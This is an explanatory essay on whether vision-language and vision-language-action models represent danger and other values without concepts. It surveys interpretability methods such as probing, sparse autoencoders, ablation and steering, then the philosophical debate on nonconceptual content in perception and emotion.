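# Do multimodal and embodied AI models represent value without concepts?

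## What is a nonconceptual representation, and which AI models are in question?

A nonconceptual representation is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, even if whoever is in that state lacks the concepts needed to describe it that way. Philosophers have debated since the early 1980s whether such states exist, mostly in human perception, and some hold that people can perceive danger, disgust or beauty in this way. AI models that take in images raise the same question. It matters most in practice when the states are value-relevant, meaning that they concern features bearing on good and bad, such as danger, harm or pleasantness, whether or not the system cares about anything.

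Suppose a kitchen robot's camera shows a knife sliding towards a child's hand. As the gap closes, some pattern of activity grows inside the robot's control network, and its arm slows down. The pattern might represent only a distance and a speed, or it might amount to the judgement a parent would make, that the child is in danger. It could also represent the scene as dangerous even though the robot lacks the concept of danger. The representation would then be inaccurate if the knife were rubber, but the robot would have no notion of danger that it could apply to a pan of hot oil or reason with afterwards.

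### Content and concepts

A state has content when it represents the world as being some way, and it is accurate if the world is that way. Crane's *The nonconceptual content of experience* shows how little this minimal notion requires with the example of a tree whose seventy rings carry the information that it is seventy years old. The robot's pattern has content in this sense if some situation would make it accurate, such as a blade about to cut the hand, and another would make it inaccurate, such as a toy knife. Some philosophers deny that carrying information is enough for content, and they disagree about whether activity in an artificial network has any.

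Crane takes a concept to be a constituent of thought that matters to inference. Someone who believes that the knife is sharp, that the peeler is sharp, and that the knife is not the peeler will be ready to conclude that at least two things are sharp. This inference is valid only because the same element, *sharp*, occurs in the first two beliefs. On this account, having a concept means having a whole set of states that are related in the right ways. Someone who believes that cheese is nutritious, for example, must at least also believe that it is edible. Likewise, a person with the concept of danger will expect dangerous things to cause harm if nobody acts, and will consider a knife in a locked drawer less worrying than a moving one.

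On this account, a machine can have a physical part that corresponds to something without having a concept of it, just as the tree has seventy rings but no concept of seventy. The account also does not require a particular underlying mechanism. Crane allows that a neural network might be the mechanism behind a set of inferentially related beliefs, so the way a model is built does not prevent it from having concepts.

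Gareth Evans, the Oxford philosopher whose work gave rise to most of this debate, added a test called the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Evans argued that a thought such as "the knife is dangerous" draws on "two separable capacities", one for thinking of the knife and one for thinking of things as dangerous, and that each can combine with others. So a cook who can think that the knife is dangerous and that the pan is clean can also think that the pan is dangerous and that the knife is clean. If she has concepts of four objects and five properties, those nine abilities let her think twenty such thoughts.

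Now suppose the robot's pattern arises only when a blade nears a hand. The robot then cannot combine danger with the pan, so the pattern fails the test. Adding a separate alarm for hot pans would not help, because the two responses would share nothing that the robot could apply to a third object. How much recombination a thinker needs is less settled. *The generality of particular thought* states the requirement for "some reasonable range" of objects and properties, argues against a strong version of Evans's constraint, and defends a weaker one.

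### Describing a state in terms its owner lacks

The two sides in the philosophical debate disagree about a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) calls the conceptual constraint. Under this rule, anyone who specifies what a person thinks or says should use only concepts that the person has. For instance, it would be wrong to describe a driver's belief that her car is in the driveway in terms of particle physics, even if that description picks out the state of affairs that makes the belief true. The rule rests on two ideas: a description of content has to be faithful to how the subject takes the world to be, and how she takes the world to be depends on the concepts she has. Most nonconceptualists accept the first idea and reject the second.

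In the kitchen example, under the conceptual constraint, an observer can say that the robot represents the hand as being in danger only if the robot has the concept of danger. A nonconceptualist about the robot would let the observer use the word "danger" because it correctly describes what the robot's state represents, whether or not the robot has the concept.

On Crane's definition, a state has nonconceptual content if and only if being in the state does not entail that the subject possesses the concepts that canonically characterise its content. A description is canonical only if it conveys how the state presents things, in this case the kitchen. One could describe the robot's pattern as a list of several thousand numbers, and the robot certainly needs no concept of those numbers. But this would not show that the pattern's content is nonconceptual, because the list does not convey how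 the pattern presents the kitchen.

The definition concerns what it takes to be in a state. Some philosophers also claim that perception and belief have different kinds of content. Richard Heck argued in 2000 that the two claims are easy to confuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is good reason to think that each implies the other, though not everyone agrees. For the robot, the claim about states is the one researchers can begin to test.

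### Where the idea comes from

Evans introduced nonconceptual content into analytic philosophy in 1982. He held that information from the perceptual systems, including the sense of the body's position, is nonconceptual. He also seems to have thought that this information stays unconscious until it becomes input to a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. Later writers adopted the general idea, often without the claim about consciousness, and have applied it in three areas.

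One area where nonconceptual content has been proposed is perceptual experience. In Crane's example, a scientist and a child look at a cathode ray tube from the same spot. Only the scientist has the concept of a cathode ray tube, yet their experiences seem to present the object in much the same way, and nonconceptual content is one proposal for what they share. Another area is subpersonal processing, which happens below the level of anything a person thinks or notices. Theories of early vision describe states that mark "zero-crossings", a technical notion used in finding edges that few people who can see have heard of. The third area is the behaviour of animals and infants. Babies who are used to seeing a screen swing through 180 degrees show renewed interest when it appears to pass through an object behind it. Psychologists explain this by saying that the babies represent the hidden object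 as solid and still there, which leaves open whether they have concepts of solidity or persistence.

The kitchen robot does not fall clearly within any of these areas. The early layers of its network can be compared to subpersonal vision, and the robot can be compared to an animal because it acts on what it detects but cannot discuss it. The definition does not require the robot to be conscious. In Evans's picture, perceptual information feeds into a system that applies concepts. Models that pass the output of an image network to a language model are roughly similar, if the language model does apply concepts.

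### What interpretability researchers mean by "concept"

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use the word "concept" in a much weaker sense. In most of their papers, a concept is any property a person can name that some unit or direction inside a network tracks. (A direction is a weighted mix of units, and a network's activations can lie further or less far along it.) *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept even more broadly, as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", and allows that there may be no human word for it.

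In interpretability, "reusable" means that the same unit of information can be identified again in different input contexts, but a concept in the philosophical sense must recur in different thoughts, including thoughts not prompted by anything in view. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a feature in an image network that responds to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoon drawings of crashes. They describe it as a unified representation of an abstract concept, which is plainly right in the interpretability sense. But its response to pictures doesn't show whether the network could think that a crash did not happen, or that a bicycle might crash tomorrow.

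Merging the two senses of "concept" would settle the question by definition. Every direction for danger that researchers found in a robot would count as a concept of danger, and a network could not have nonconceptual content, whatever experiments showed. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the difference in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* when they call representations of objects, properties and relations "concepts, loosely speaking".

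"Feature" causes similar trouble. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things the word can refer to: single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and parts of a circuit. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out a deeper inconsistency, that the same authors use "feature" both for parts of a network and for things in the world, such as a cat's whiskers. Philosophers call whatever inside the system does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. In the kitchen, the vehicle would be a pattern of activations, and finding that pattern would still leave open whether it stands for danger, sharpness or mere closeness.

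### The three kinds of model

The simplest kind is a network trained only on images. A common design, the vision transformer, cuts a picture into small patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers in which they influence one another. DINOv2 is a widely used example. Its output is a set of vectors, and producing labels or object outlines from them requires an additional component. CLIP's image encoder also takes only pictures as input, but it was trained on images paired with text, so language has shaped it and it does not belong in this class. A network trained to sort photographs under verbal labels is a borderline case.

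A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. It has three parts. The vision encoder turns the image into vectors, as above. The projection, a learned map, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and words as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. Given a photograph of the kitchen, a VLM can produce the sentence "the child may get cut", which an image-only network cannot do.

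A vision-language-action model (VLA) adds an action head, so it outputs movement. The kitchen robot runs on a VLA. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. In OpenVLA, two vision encoders (one of them DINOv2) feed a language model, Llama 2, which predicts coded actions the way it would otherwise predict words. A decoder then turns the codes into commands for the arm. In π0.5, a ready-made VLM processes the images and the instruction, while a separate network, the "action expert", generates a smooth trajectory. VLAs may also receive readings of the robot's posture, and each movement changes what the camera shows next.

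OpenVLA computes its actions from the last layer of the language model, while the action expert in π0.5 can also draw on intermediate layers. In π0.5, information about the knife's blade could therefore in principle reach the arm without passing through the layer from which a VLM would produce words.

### Four ways of looking inside

Researchers have four main methods for finding out what such models represent. These methods concern what information a state carries and what it does, but none by itself tests whether the state recombines with others as a concept should.

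A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a network's internal activations. For the robot, they might record the activation vector *x* on thousands of camera frames, label each frame with the distance between blade and hand, and fit weights *W* and an offset *b* so that *Wx + b* comes close to the label. Success on new frames shows that the activations contain the information in a readily available form, but not that the network uses it, because activations can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on random labels, and they trust the result only to the extent that the probe does better on the real ones. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes for the same reason, and warn that a failed probe does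 not prove the information is absent.

With a probe, the researcher has to decide beforehand what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can suggest properties nobody thought to test. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training penalizes both poor reconstruction and the use of too many features at once. Stevens and colleagues used a dictionary of 24,576 features on CLIP, then looked at which image patches activated each feature most strongly to guess what it tracks. The dictionary is only one way of dividing up the activations, though. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the features stay the same when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. A general feature can also fail to activate in cases that a narrower feature covers, so a "danger" feature might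 miss knives because a "knife" feature already represents them.

Lesions test whether a state affects what a model does. The term comes from the study of brain damage, and interpretability researchers usually call the method ablation. They remove a unit, a feature or a direction and see what changes. To lesion a direction that a probe has found, they subtract the component along that direction from each activation vector. Stevens and colleagues set chosen SAE features to new values, rebuilt the activations, and added back whatever the SAE had failed to capture, so that nothing else changed. This let them suppress "sand" or "grass" in a model that labels regions of a picture while leaving its treatment of the rest of the scene intact. If the robot no longer slows for the knife after a lesion, the removed direction contributed to the slowing. An unchanged response is harder to interpret, since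 networks often hold the same information in several places. Removal can also damage neighbouring information.

To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its activations while it runs and watch how it behaves. They can get the vector by averaging the activations for two contrasting sets of inputs and taking the difference, or by using the weights of a probe. Buurmeijer and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the activations that brings a probe's reading within set limits. For example, if a probe for the arm's speed has weights (3, 4), its current reading is 12 and the limit is 7, the reading has to fall by 5. The smallest change that achieves this is −5 × (3, 4) / 25, or (−0.6, −0.8). Real activation vectors are far longer, but the calculation is the same. The method kept π0.5 closer to chosen limits, both in simulation and on a physical robot. It added about 1 per cent to computing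 time, and the robot could still do its tasks.

Successful steering is good evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but weaker evidence about what the direction represents, because adding a direction can change several features at once or work through a route the model does not normally use. Suppose researchers added the supposed danger direction while the robot was wiping an empty worktop, and the arm slowed down. They would know that the direction can slow the arm, but not whether it represents danger, represents a blade near a hand, or merely slows movement.

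## Does perception represent more than the perceiver has concepts for?

Probes, lesions and steering can show what information a state carries and what the state does, but they don't by themselves settle whether its content is nonconceptual. Philosophers have debated that question mostly in relation to people and animals. Conceptualists, led by John McDowell and Bill Brewer, hold that perceptual experience can represent only what the perceiver has concepts for, and nonconceptualists deny this.

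Roskies (2004), in *Enzo and Me*, illustrates the dispute with a wine tasting. An expert and a novice try a 1982 Château Petrus. The expert mentions strong tannins, cassis and a hint of butterscotch, while the novice can say only that it is a complex red and the best she has ever tasted. A conceptualist says that the wine tastes different to each of them, because the novice lacks the expert's concepts. A nonconceptualist can say that it tastes the same to both and that only their judgements differ.

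### Shades of colour

Evans doubted that people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. Most people can see the difference between two very similar reds, red27 and red29, but would call both of them red and have no concept of either exact shade. If someone can see red27 without having the concept *red27*, her experience has nonconceptual content. The same reasoning applies to shapes, textures and musical pitch.

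McDowell replied that Evans had considered only general concepts, such as *red* or *chartreuse*. Someone looking at the chip can also think *that shade*, using a demonstrative concept, which picks something out by pointing to it. This concept is as precise as her experience because the chip itself determines which shade she means. McDowell and Brewer add that a concept must be usable in thought after the sample has gone, if only briefly, so having the concept *that shade* requires an ability to recognise the shade again.

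Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, uses this condition to argue against them. He imagines a woman who can always tell two similar greens apart when they are side by side. An examiner then shows her one of them ten times, asking each time whether it is the chip that was on her left. She says yes five times and no five times. She cannot re-identify the shade, so by McDowell's condition she has no demonstrative concept of it, although she saw how it differed from the other. Kelly thinks such cases are common.

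Kelly's view is supported by Diana Raffman's observation, cited in Peacocke's *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?* (2001), that people can discriminate far more finely than they can remember or identify. But this evidence need not be decisive, because McDowell and Brewer hold that experience *must* be conceptual. A merely possible perceiver with a poor memory for shades would be enough to refute them.

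Conceptualists can give up the condition instead. Brewer revised it in 2005, and a year later Philippe Chuard examined several versions and argued that having a demonstrative concept requires none of them. Kelly offers some support for this. He notes that while the chip is in view, a person can think that *that shade* is darker than a McIntosh apple and lighter than a red Burgundy, which looks like the recombination that Evans's generality constraint requires. Kelly still keeps the condition because he thinks that if someone saw the same triangle ten times and could only guess whether it was the shape from before, we would have to conclude that she did not know what that shape was.

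Peacocke's objection would stand even if human memory were perfect. Nobody can recognise a shade the first time they see it, but that first experience is already precise. He also thinks it would not help to drop recognition and rely on pointing alone. Seeing the shade makes the thought *that shade* available, so the content of the seeing cannot come from the thought. Brewer answers that seeing the shade just is entertaining a content that includes *that shade*, so the experience does not cause the demonstrative thought. Roskies disagrees, arguing that forming a new demonstrative concept takes attention, and that experience must already contain something to attend to.

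If the conceptualist's reply succeeds, it shows that people have a concept for every shade they see. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this would not show that they need the concept to see the shade. The reply would therefore remove one reason for believing in nonconceptual content without giving a reason for conceptualism.

### Analogue format

Other arguments concern the form in which perception carries information. Fred Dretske said that a state carries the information that something is F in digital form if it carries nothing more about the thing than what follows from its being F, and in analogue form if it carries more. The sentence "the knife is near the hand" leaves open the knife's angle and colour, while a photograph of the knife near the hand shows both. Dretske thought that perception works like the photograph and belief like the sentence. McDowell accepts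 that detail is lost between seeing and believing, but he describes the loss as a step from a more specific conceptual content (*coloured thus*) to a less specific one (*red*).

Peacocke points out that perceived distance has no units. Someone who sees a table across the room sees it as a definite distance away, but not as a particular number of inches or centimetres. He argues that propositions alone cannot capture this. A conceptualist could propose the demonstrative *that far*, but the dispute about shades would then arise for distances too.

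In a narrower sense, an "analogue" representation is one that varies continuously with a magnitude, as the height of mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature. In *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, Beck (2011) argues that these representations fail to recombine as concepts should. Animals, and people who are not counting, estimate number, length and duration according to Weber's law, which means that whether they can tell two amounts apart depends on the ratio between them. Suppose an animal needs one amount to be at least a quarter larger than the other to tell them apart. It can represent 8 as fewer than 10, and 9 as fewer than 12, but not 8 as fewer than 9, or 10 as fewer than 12. If it had a concept of each number and a concept of *fewer than*, it should be able to combine them in all four ways.

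The animal's limit comes from the format itself, since nearby amounts produce nearly the same state. One objection is that the animal has the concepts and noise gets in the way, just as a person who understands every word may lose track of a very long sentence. But the person's limit is one of memory, which an aid such as pen and paper can lift. Critics have raised other objections, which Beck answered in 2014, and the argument remains unsettled. One advantage of the argument is that it predicts which combinations will fail.

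Heck made a similar case in 2007 about cognitive maps, the internal layouts that people and animals use to find their way. Toribio, in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, explains that such a map represents each landmark through the movements that lead to it. Someone can therefore represent the bakery as being on the corner without being able to represent it anywhere else, or to represent the bank as being on that corner. A map also has no negation. Heck holds that perceptual experience has the same sort of structure.

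Jerry Fodor compared early perception to pictures. Any part of a picture of a giraffe is a picture of part of the giraffe, whereas "John loves" is not a meaningful unit of the sentence "John loves Mary". He cited an experiment George Sperling published in 1960 as evidence that the mind contains picture-like states. Sperling showed people a grid of twelve letters and digits for 50 milliseconds. They could usually report no more than four, though they insisted they had seen nearly all of them. But when a tone just after the grid vanished indicated which row to report, they could report almost all of any row. So nearly all twelve characters must have been available for a moment. Fodor concluded that the effort of bringing the information under concepts limits how much people can report.

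Toribio objects that, on Fodor's account, a person's concepts still determine which of this information becomes part of her experience. The picture-like store would have nonconceptual content only at a subpersonal level. Toribio thinks Heck's version avoids the problem, because people do rely on cognitive maps when they form beliefs and decide where to go.

### Learners, infants and animals

Peacocke also argues from the way people learn concepts by looking. Someone learning the concept *pyramid* from examples must see enough to justify calling the thing a pyramid, or looking would not teach her the concept. But her experience cannot already contain the concept, because she has not learned it yet. Peacocke concludes that she sees the thing as pyramid-shaped without having the concept. Roskies argues further that conceptualists must treat such concepts as innate, which she considers biologically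 and psychologically implausible.

A conceptualist could say that the learner sees the pyramid through simpler concepts, such as *flat* and *pointed*. Crane mentions a similar option for his scientist and child, who might both see the cathode ray tube as grey, shiny and tubular. But the same question then arises about how the learner acquired the simpler concepts. The regress has to end in either experience without concepts or innate concepts. The argument doesn't refute a conceptualist who accepts a small stock of innate concepts, but that conceptualist now has to defend the claim that some concepts are innate.

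By 2001 Peacocke had come to regard the comparison with animals and infants as the most important argument. A dog and its owner both see a brown tree on a green lawn. If the dog has no concepts of trees or colours, its perception of them is nonconceptual, and if the owner's perception is similar enough, part of hers is nonconceptual too. Many conceptualists reject the last step because they think human and animal minds differ in kind.

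The step about the dog's concepts depends on what a concept is. If having the concept of a tree only requires telling trees from other things and acting suitably, the dog has it. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke credits even young babies with a concept of an object. In *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, Bermúdez and Macpherson take the much stricter view that having a concept requires being able to give reasons for one's inferences, which only language users can do. Evans's constraint falls between these positions. Many researchers think that infants track objects with a specialised system whose representations they cannot use to think about anything else. If so, infants represent objects but do not meet Evans's constraint.

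In 1992 Peacocke argued that a creature with no concepts could not have nonconceptual content, at least about space. To represent places in an objective world, a creature has to recognise them again and keep track of its own changing position, and he thought this required a simple concept of itself. Bermúdez replied that a creature can keep track of its position without such a concept, and by 2002 Peacocke agreed. Peacocke's earlier argument would have ruled out spatial content in an image-only network without concepts.

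### Can a state without concepts justify a belief?

McDowell and Brewer argue that experience must have conceptual content because it can give a person reasons for her beliefs. Seeing a red traffic light gives her a reason to believe that it is red, whereas a bump on the head could only cause her to believe it. In their view, one state can be a reason for another only if both have conceptual content, so an experience without concepts would have no bearing on what she ought to believe. McDowell adds that a rational thinker must be able to examine whether her reason is a good one, and he doubts that she could do so if either the reason or the belief it supports lay outside her concepts. This is the strongest case for conceptualism because it would apply however rich experience seems to be.

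Heck (2000), in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, concedes that some ways of developing Evans's idea are open to this objection, but defends one that is not. Heck argues, broadly, that a content can be consistent with a belief, or make it more probable, without being built from concepts. If an experience accurately represents two sticks as equally long, then the belief that they are equally long is true.

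Peacocke explains in more detail how the step from experience to judgement can be rational. A viewer can see the same figure as a square or as a diamond. When she sees it as a diamond, she sees it as symmetrical about the lines that bisect its angles, and when she sees it as a square, she sees it as symmetrical about the lines that bisect its sides. She can do this without the concepts of symmetry or bisection. But part of having the concept *diamond* is being ready to apply it to things that look the first way, so that look gives her a good reason to judge that the figure is a diamond. She can also examine this reason by asking whether something's looking *that way* is a reason to call it a diamond. She needs concepts to ask this, but thinking about the look does not make the look itself conceptual.

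Brewer objects that this does not explain how the viewer herself appreciates her experience as a reason, unless one accepts a foundationalist theory of knowledge and its difficulties. Chuard, in *Perceptual reasons*, maintains that nonconceptualists could accept the premises of Brewer's own argument from justification and still reject its conclusion. Byrne (2005), in *Perception and conceptual content*, also finds the argument faulty, although he favours conceptualism on other grounds. Brewer has since changed his view, and argues in *Perception and Content* that experience has no representational content, because it presents physical things to us directly.

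### Different states or different contents?

Heck distinguishes two forms of nonconceptualism, and the difference affects how much these arguments can establish. On the state view, perceiving something does not require the concepts that describe it, whereas believing it does. On the content view, perception and belief have different kinds of content.

Suppose a colour chemist believes that a chip is red27, while a customer who lacks the concept sees that it is. The chemist's belief and the customer's experience might have the same content. Every claim in the argument from shades would then be true, but the argument would establish only the state view. The arguments from infants and animals have the same limitation, and Byrne concludes that neither line of argument supports the content view. It is also natural to say that people often believe just what they see, which suggests that beliefs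 and experiences can share content. The arguments from Beck and from Heck's cognitive maps are better placed to support the content view, because they concern how the content is structured.

Bermúdez thinks the state view is not enough by itself. If perceptions and beliefs have the same kind of content, something else must explain why only beliefs require concepts. Saying that they have different functions in the mind mostly restates the puzzle, and he sees no reason why the way an experience feels should free it from concepts. A difference in content would solve the puzzle. Toribio reaches the same conclusion from the requirement that a description of content be faithful to how the subject takes the world to be. That depends on the subject's capacities, so we should not attribute conceptual content to a creature that lacks the concepts.

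These arguments are persuasive if the point of ascribing content is to explain what a creature does. They are less persuasive for someone like Robert Stalnaker, who treats all content as a set of possible situations and so recognizes only one kind.

Schmidt, in *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough*, suggests asking which concepts a state *uses* rather than which concepts its owner has. Opening a German bank account requires an address, but that reveals little about what a bank account is. Similarly, a state might occur only in creatures that have certain concepts, yet not use those concepts. Her question suits a vision-language model better because a state in the vision encoder might represent danger without using a concept of danger, even if the language model has one.

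### Insulation from background knowledge

The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, which have arrowheads pointing inwards or outwards, still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal. Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, takes such cases as signs of a visual module, a system that works only with its own input and built-in resources. In 2006 Athanassios Raftopoulos and Müller built on this idea, proposing that content is nonconceptual if and only if it comes from processes that the perceiver's knowledge and beliefs cannot influence. An experimenter could apply this criterion by changing what a system knows and checking whether its perceptual state changes.

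A counterexample comes from a 2006 experiment in which Hansen and colleagues asked people to adjust the colour of a banana in a picture until it looked grey. People made it slightly blue, and a banana that was actually grey still looked yellowish to them. So knowledge of bananas can alter the colour people see. But someone who had never heard of bananas could have the same experience by looking at something faintly yellow. Fiona Macpherson concludes that experience can be influenced by knowledge and still be nonconceptual.

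Toribio, in *Nonconceptualism and the Cognitive Impenetrability of Early Vision*, argues that the criterion fails even for the earliest stages of vision. Raftopoulos (2014), in *Nonconceptual content*, replies to her objection, which he summarises as the charge that he treats a question about what a state consists in as a question about its causes. The banana result favours Toribio, because how a state came about is a separate question from what it takes to be in that state. Insulation is therefore better treated as evidence of nonconceptual content than as its definition.

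A state can also be insulated in the other direction, so that it never enters into reasoning. For example, speakers follow rules of grammar that they cannot state or draw conclusions from. This kind of insulation is more directly relevant to whether a state involves concepts, because a concept has to be available for inference.

### Which arguments need a conscious subject?

Peacocke and Kelly present the argument from shades as a claim about conscious experience, and Peacocke says that nonconceptual content is part of what an experience is like. Roskies concludes that nonconceptual content must enter the learner's awareness. Applying either argument unchanged to a network requires assuming that the network is conscious. The argument from justification applies only to a subject that has reasons and can reflect on them, so it doesn't count against nonconceptual content in machines until someone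 shows that a machine is such a subject.

Beck's argument about recombination needs no such assumption, and neither do Dretske's distinction, the structural part of Heck's argument about maps, or the insulation test. In the argument from animals, the inference from the dog's experience to its owner's requires both to be conscious, but the argument's other claim, that a creature's behaviour is best explained by representations it has no concepts for, does not. Evans thought that hearing gives an organism information about direction once the input guides its behaviour in a useful way, whether or not the organism is conscious. His example of perception without experience was blindsight. People with this condition say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when an experimenter makes them guess what is there, they do much better than chance.

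Healthy people may show something similar. In the Titchener illusion, two equal discs look unequal because small circles surround one and large circles surround the other. When people reach for a solid disc in this arrangement, their fingers open to fit its true size. This suggests that a state can guide the hand without matching what the person seems to see, though researchers disagree about how separate the two visual systems involved are.

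Even with consciousness set aside, philosophers disagree about whether such states really represent anything. McDowell regards content below the level of the person as merely "as if" content, a convenient way of describing a mechanism. Tyler Burge, Frances Egan and Bermúdez have defended interpreting such content more literally in cognitive science. McDowell's objection applies to a robot's control network at least as much as to the early stages of human vision.

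## Can value be perceived without evaluative concepts?

Most examples in the general debate about nonconceptual perception are shades, shapes and distances, which are not good or bad in themselves. But someone who sees a snarling dog running towards her also seems to perceive that it is dangerous, perhaps before she has any thought about danger. Philosophers who hold that people perceive value often say that people do so through emotion. On the perceptual theory of emotion, to fear the dog is to perceive it as fearsome, and to feel disgust at rotten mushrooms is to perceive them as disgusting.

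Emotional nonconceptualism, which is separate from the perceptual theory, holds that emotions represent things as good or bad in particular ways, and that a creature can have these emotions without the concepts that describe those ways. A toddler who fears a dog represents it as fearsome, even if she has no concept of the fearsome. In *Emotions Inside Out*, Tappolet defends this claim while staying neutral on the perceptual theory. In *Emotion as High-Level Perception*, Yip accepts the perceptual theory but rejects nonconceptualism, arguing that emotions are conceptual perceptions. On this view, to be afraid is to see a situation in terms of a threat to something one cares about, much as one can see the duck-rabbit drawing as a rabbit.

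### From shades of red to degrees of fear

Tappolet argues that nearly all the main arguments for nonconceptual perception also apply to basic emotions such as fear and disgust. Fear ranges from slight unease to terror. If its intensity corresponds to how fearsome a thing is, people can feel many more degrees of fearsomeness than they have concepts for, since words like "scary" and "horrifying" cover only a few of them. A conceptualist could reply that a frightened person can always think *that fearsome*, just as McDowell said a person seeing a color can think *that shade*. The dispute about memory and recognition would then start again.

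Her argument from learning avoids this problem. People plausibly acquire concepts such as *disgusting* and *admirable* by feeling disgust and admiration, so the early feelings cannot contain those concepts. But this shows only that the feeling comes before the concept. A child might learn *disgusting* as a word for whatever causes a certain feeling, even if that feeling doesn't represent anything as disgusting.

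Like perceived distance, emotional intensity has no units. A furious bull is more fearsome than an irritated cow and less fearsome than a dozen furious bulls, but nobody experiences it as having a certain number of units of fearsomeness. Tappolet combines this with Beck's argument that analogue representations fail to recombine as concepts should. She imagines four cheeses whose disgustingness is 38, 40, 47 and 50, and a person who, like a pigeon counting pecks, cannot tell two amounts apart when the smaller is more than nine-tenths of the larger. This person's disgust can rank the 40 below the 50 and the 38 below the 47, but not the 38 below the 40.

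Tappolet says that it would be nice to have empirical confirmation, and notes that evaluative properties do not correspond to measurable quantities. The calculation also uses ratios, but she says that emotional rankings are only ordinal, and an ordinal ranking has no ratios. The argument would work without ratios if disgust ranked things that differ greatly in disgustingness but failed to rank things that differ only slightly. An experiment could test this by asking people to choose between pairs of unpleasant smells.

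Tappolet also appeals to emotions that persist against a person's better judgement. Someone can fear a tiny spider that she knows to be harmless, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Tappolet argues that the person does not contradict herself, because her fear represents the spider nonconceptually while her judgement uses concepts. Such cases are good evidence that fear is not a judgement, but weaker evidence that it is nonconceptual, because Yip can say that the person sees the spider *as a threat*, using that concept, while believing that it is not one.

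### How fear could justify a judgement

Fear of an approaching storm seems to give a person some reason to judge that the storm is fearsome. McDowell and Brewer's account of justification implies that fear could not give such a reason if it lacked conceptual content. Tappolet rejects their account and considers replacing it with reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. But emotions are not very reliable, since people fear harmless spiders and fail to fear climate change. Reliabilism would also allow a person's judgement to be justified by something she has no access to.

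Tappolet prefers Arnon Cahen's 2017 proposal about perception. Cahen explains what a nonconceptual state represents through the activities its subject finds "primitively compelling", meaning that the subject takes herself to have a reason for them that does not derive from another reason. Someone who sees a mug as graspable finds it appropriate to grasp it. Likewise, someone who fears a storm finds it compelling to take shelter, and a frightened bird finds it compelling to fly away. Someone who has learned the concept of fearsomeness also finds it compelling to judge that the storm is fearsome. Tappolet admits that this leaves open the important question of how finding something compelling, which is a psychological fact, could amount to having a reason.

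The other objection is that many emotions start from thoughts. A person might hear a weather report, believe that the storm is dangerous, and become afraid as a result, so it can seem that the fear must involve concepts. Tappolet could concede that such fears have conceptual content, but she thinks this would make it hard to explain what they share with the fear of someone who just hears thunder. Fear that starts from a weather report also has unit-free degrees and can outlast the belief that there is danger. She concludes that emotions have their own format whatever triggers them, and calls this an empirical hypothesis.

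### Being moved by something unfamiliar

Mitchell's *On the Non-Conceptual Content of Affective-Evaluative Experience* argues for nonconceptual content in a much narrower class of cases. Mitchell defines an affective-evaluative experience as a conscious state that represents an object as having a particular value through a felt attitude for or against it. For example, a gallery visitor might feel drawn to a painting and, through that feeling, experience it as beautiful. He does not rest his case on fine differences between values, because a novice who can feel that *Starry Night* and the *Mona Lisa* are beautiful in different ways could still think of each as having *that kind of beauty*.

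Mitchell's main example is a woman who sees sublime art for the first time, in Caspar David Friedrich's *Wanderer above the Sea of Fog*. The painting moves her, and she feels that something about it matters, but she has no idea what. In Mitchell's view, she represents its sublimity without having the concept. She could not recognise the same quality once the painting was out of sight, or use it as a reason to judge that the painting is sublime. He treats both abilities as conditions for conceptual content.

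A conceptualist may reply that the viewer merely has an odd feeling and does not represent sublimity. Mitchell answers that she can make remarks such as "it's not like anything else I've seen", which would be hard to explain if she were completely blind to the quality. After learning about the sublime, she might also remember the painting and realise what had moved her. But her new concept could reshape the memory, so Mitchell has to stipulate that it does not. He also offers weaker versions of his claim, on which she represents some other value, or only that the painting is significant in a positive or negative way. These are easier to accept, but the weakest would establish only a nonconceptual sense of good or bad.

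Tappolet thinks that a nonconceptual fear can support the judgement that a storm is fearsome, whereas Mitchell holds that an experience with nonconceptual content cannot ground the matching judgement. They disagree partly because Tappolet is describing an adult who has the concept as well as the fear, while Mitchell is describing a novice who could not understand the judgement. But they would also disagree about some adults. An adult's familiar fear of dogs would meet Mitchell's conditions for being conceptual if she can recognise the same fearsomeness again, and Tappolet would deny that this fear is conceptual.

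### Does awareness of value come before the emotion?

Tappolet and Mitchell both assume that an emotional feeling can itself present value. The content-priority view instead holds that a person is first aware of the value and then responds to it with an emotion. Jean Moritz Müller (2021), in *In Defence of the Content-Priority View of Emotion*, argues for this order (he is not the Müller who wrote about visual modules). Skin can burn in response to sunlight without anyone being aware of the sunlight, but a chess player who moves her queen in response to a pawn must have noticed the pawn. Müller holds that emotions are like the chess player's response, because people feel them for reasons.

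Müller adds that the reason has to involve value. Suppose Mary fears a dog because it is aggressive and has sharp teeth. Someone who relied on the dog to guard their house might be pleased by those features. The features explain Mary's fear only if she takes them to make the dog dangerous, so Müller concludes that she must already have been aware of the danger.

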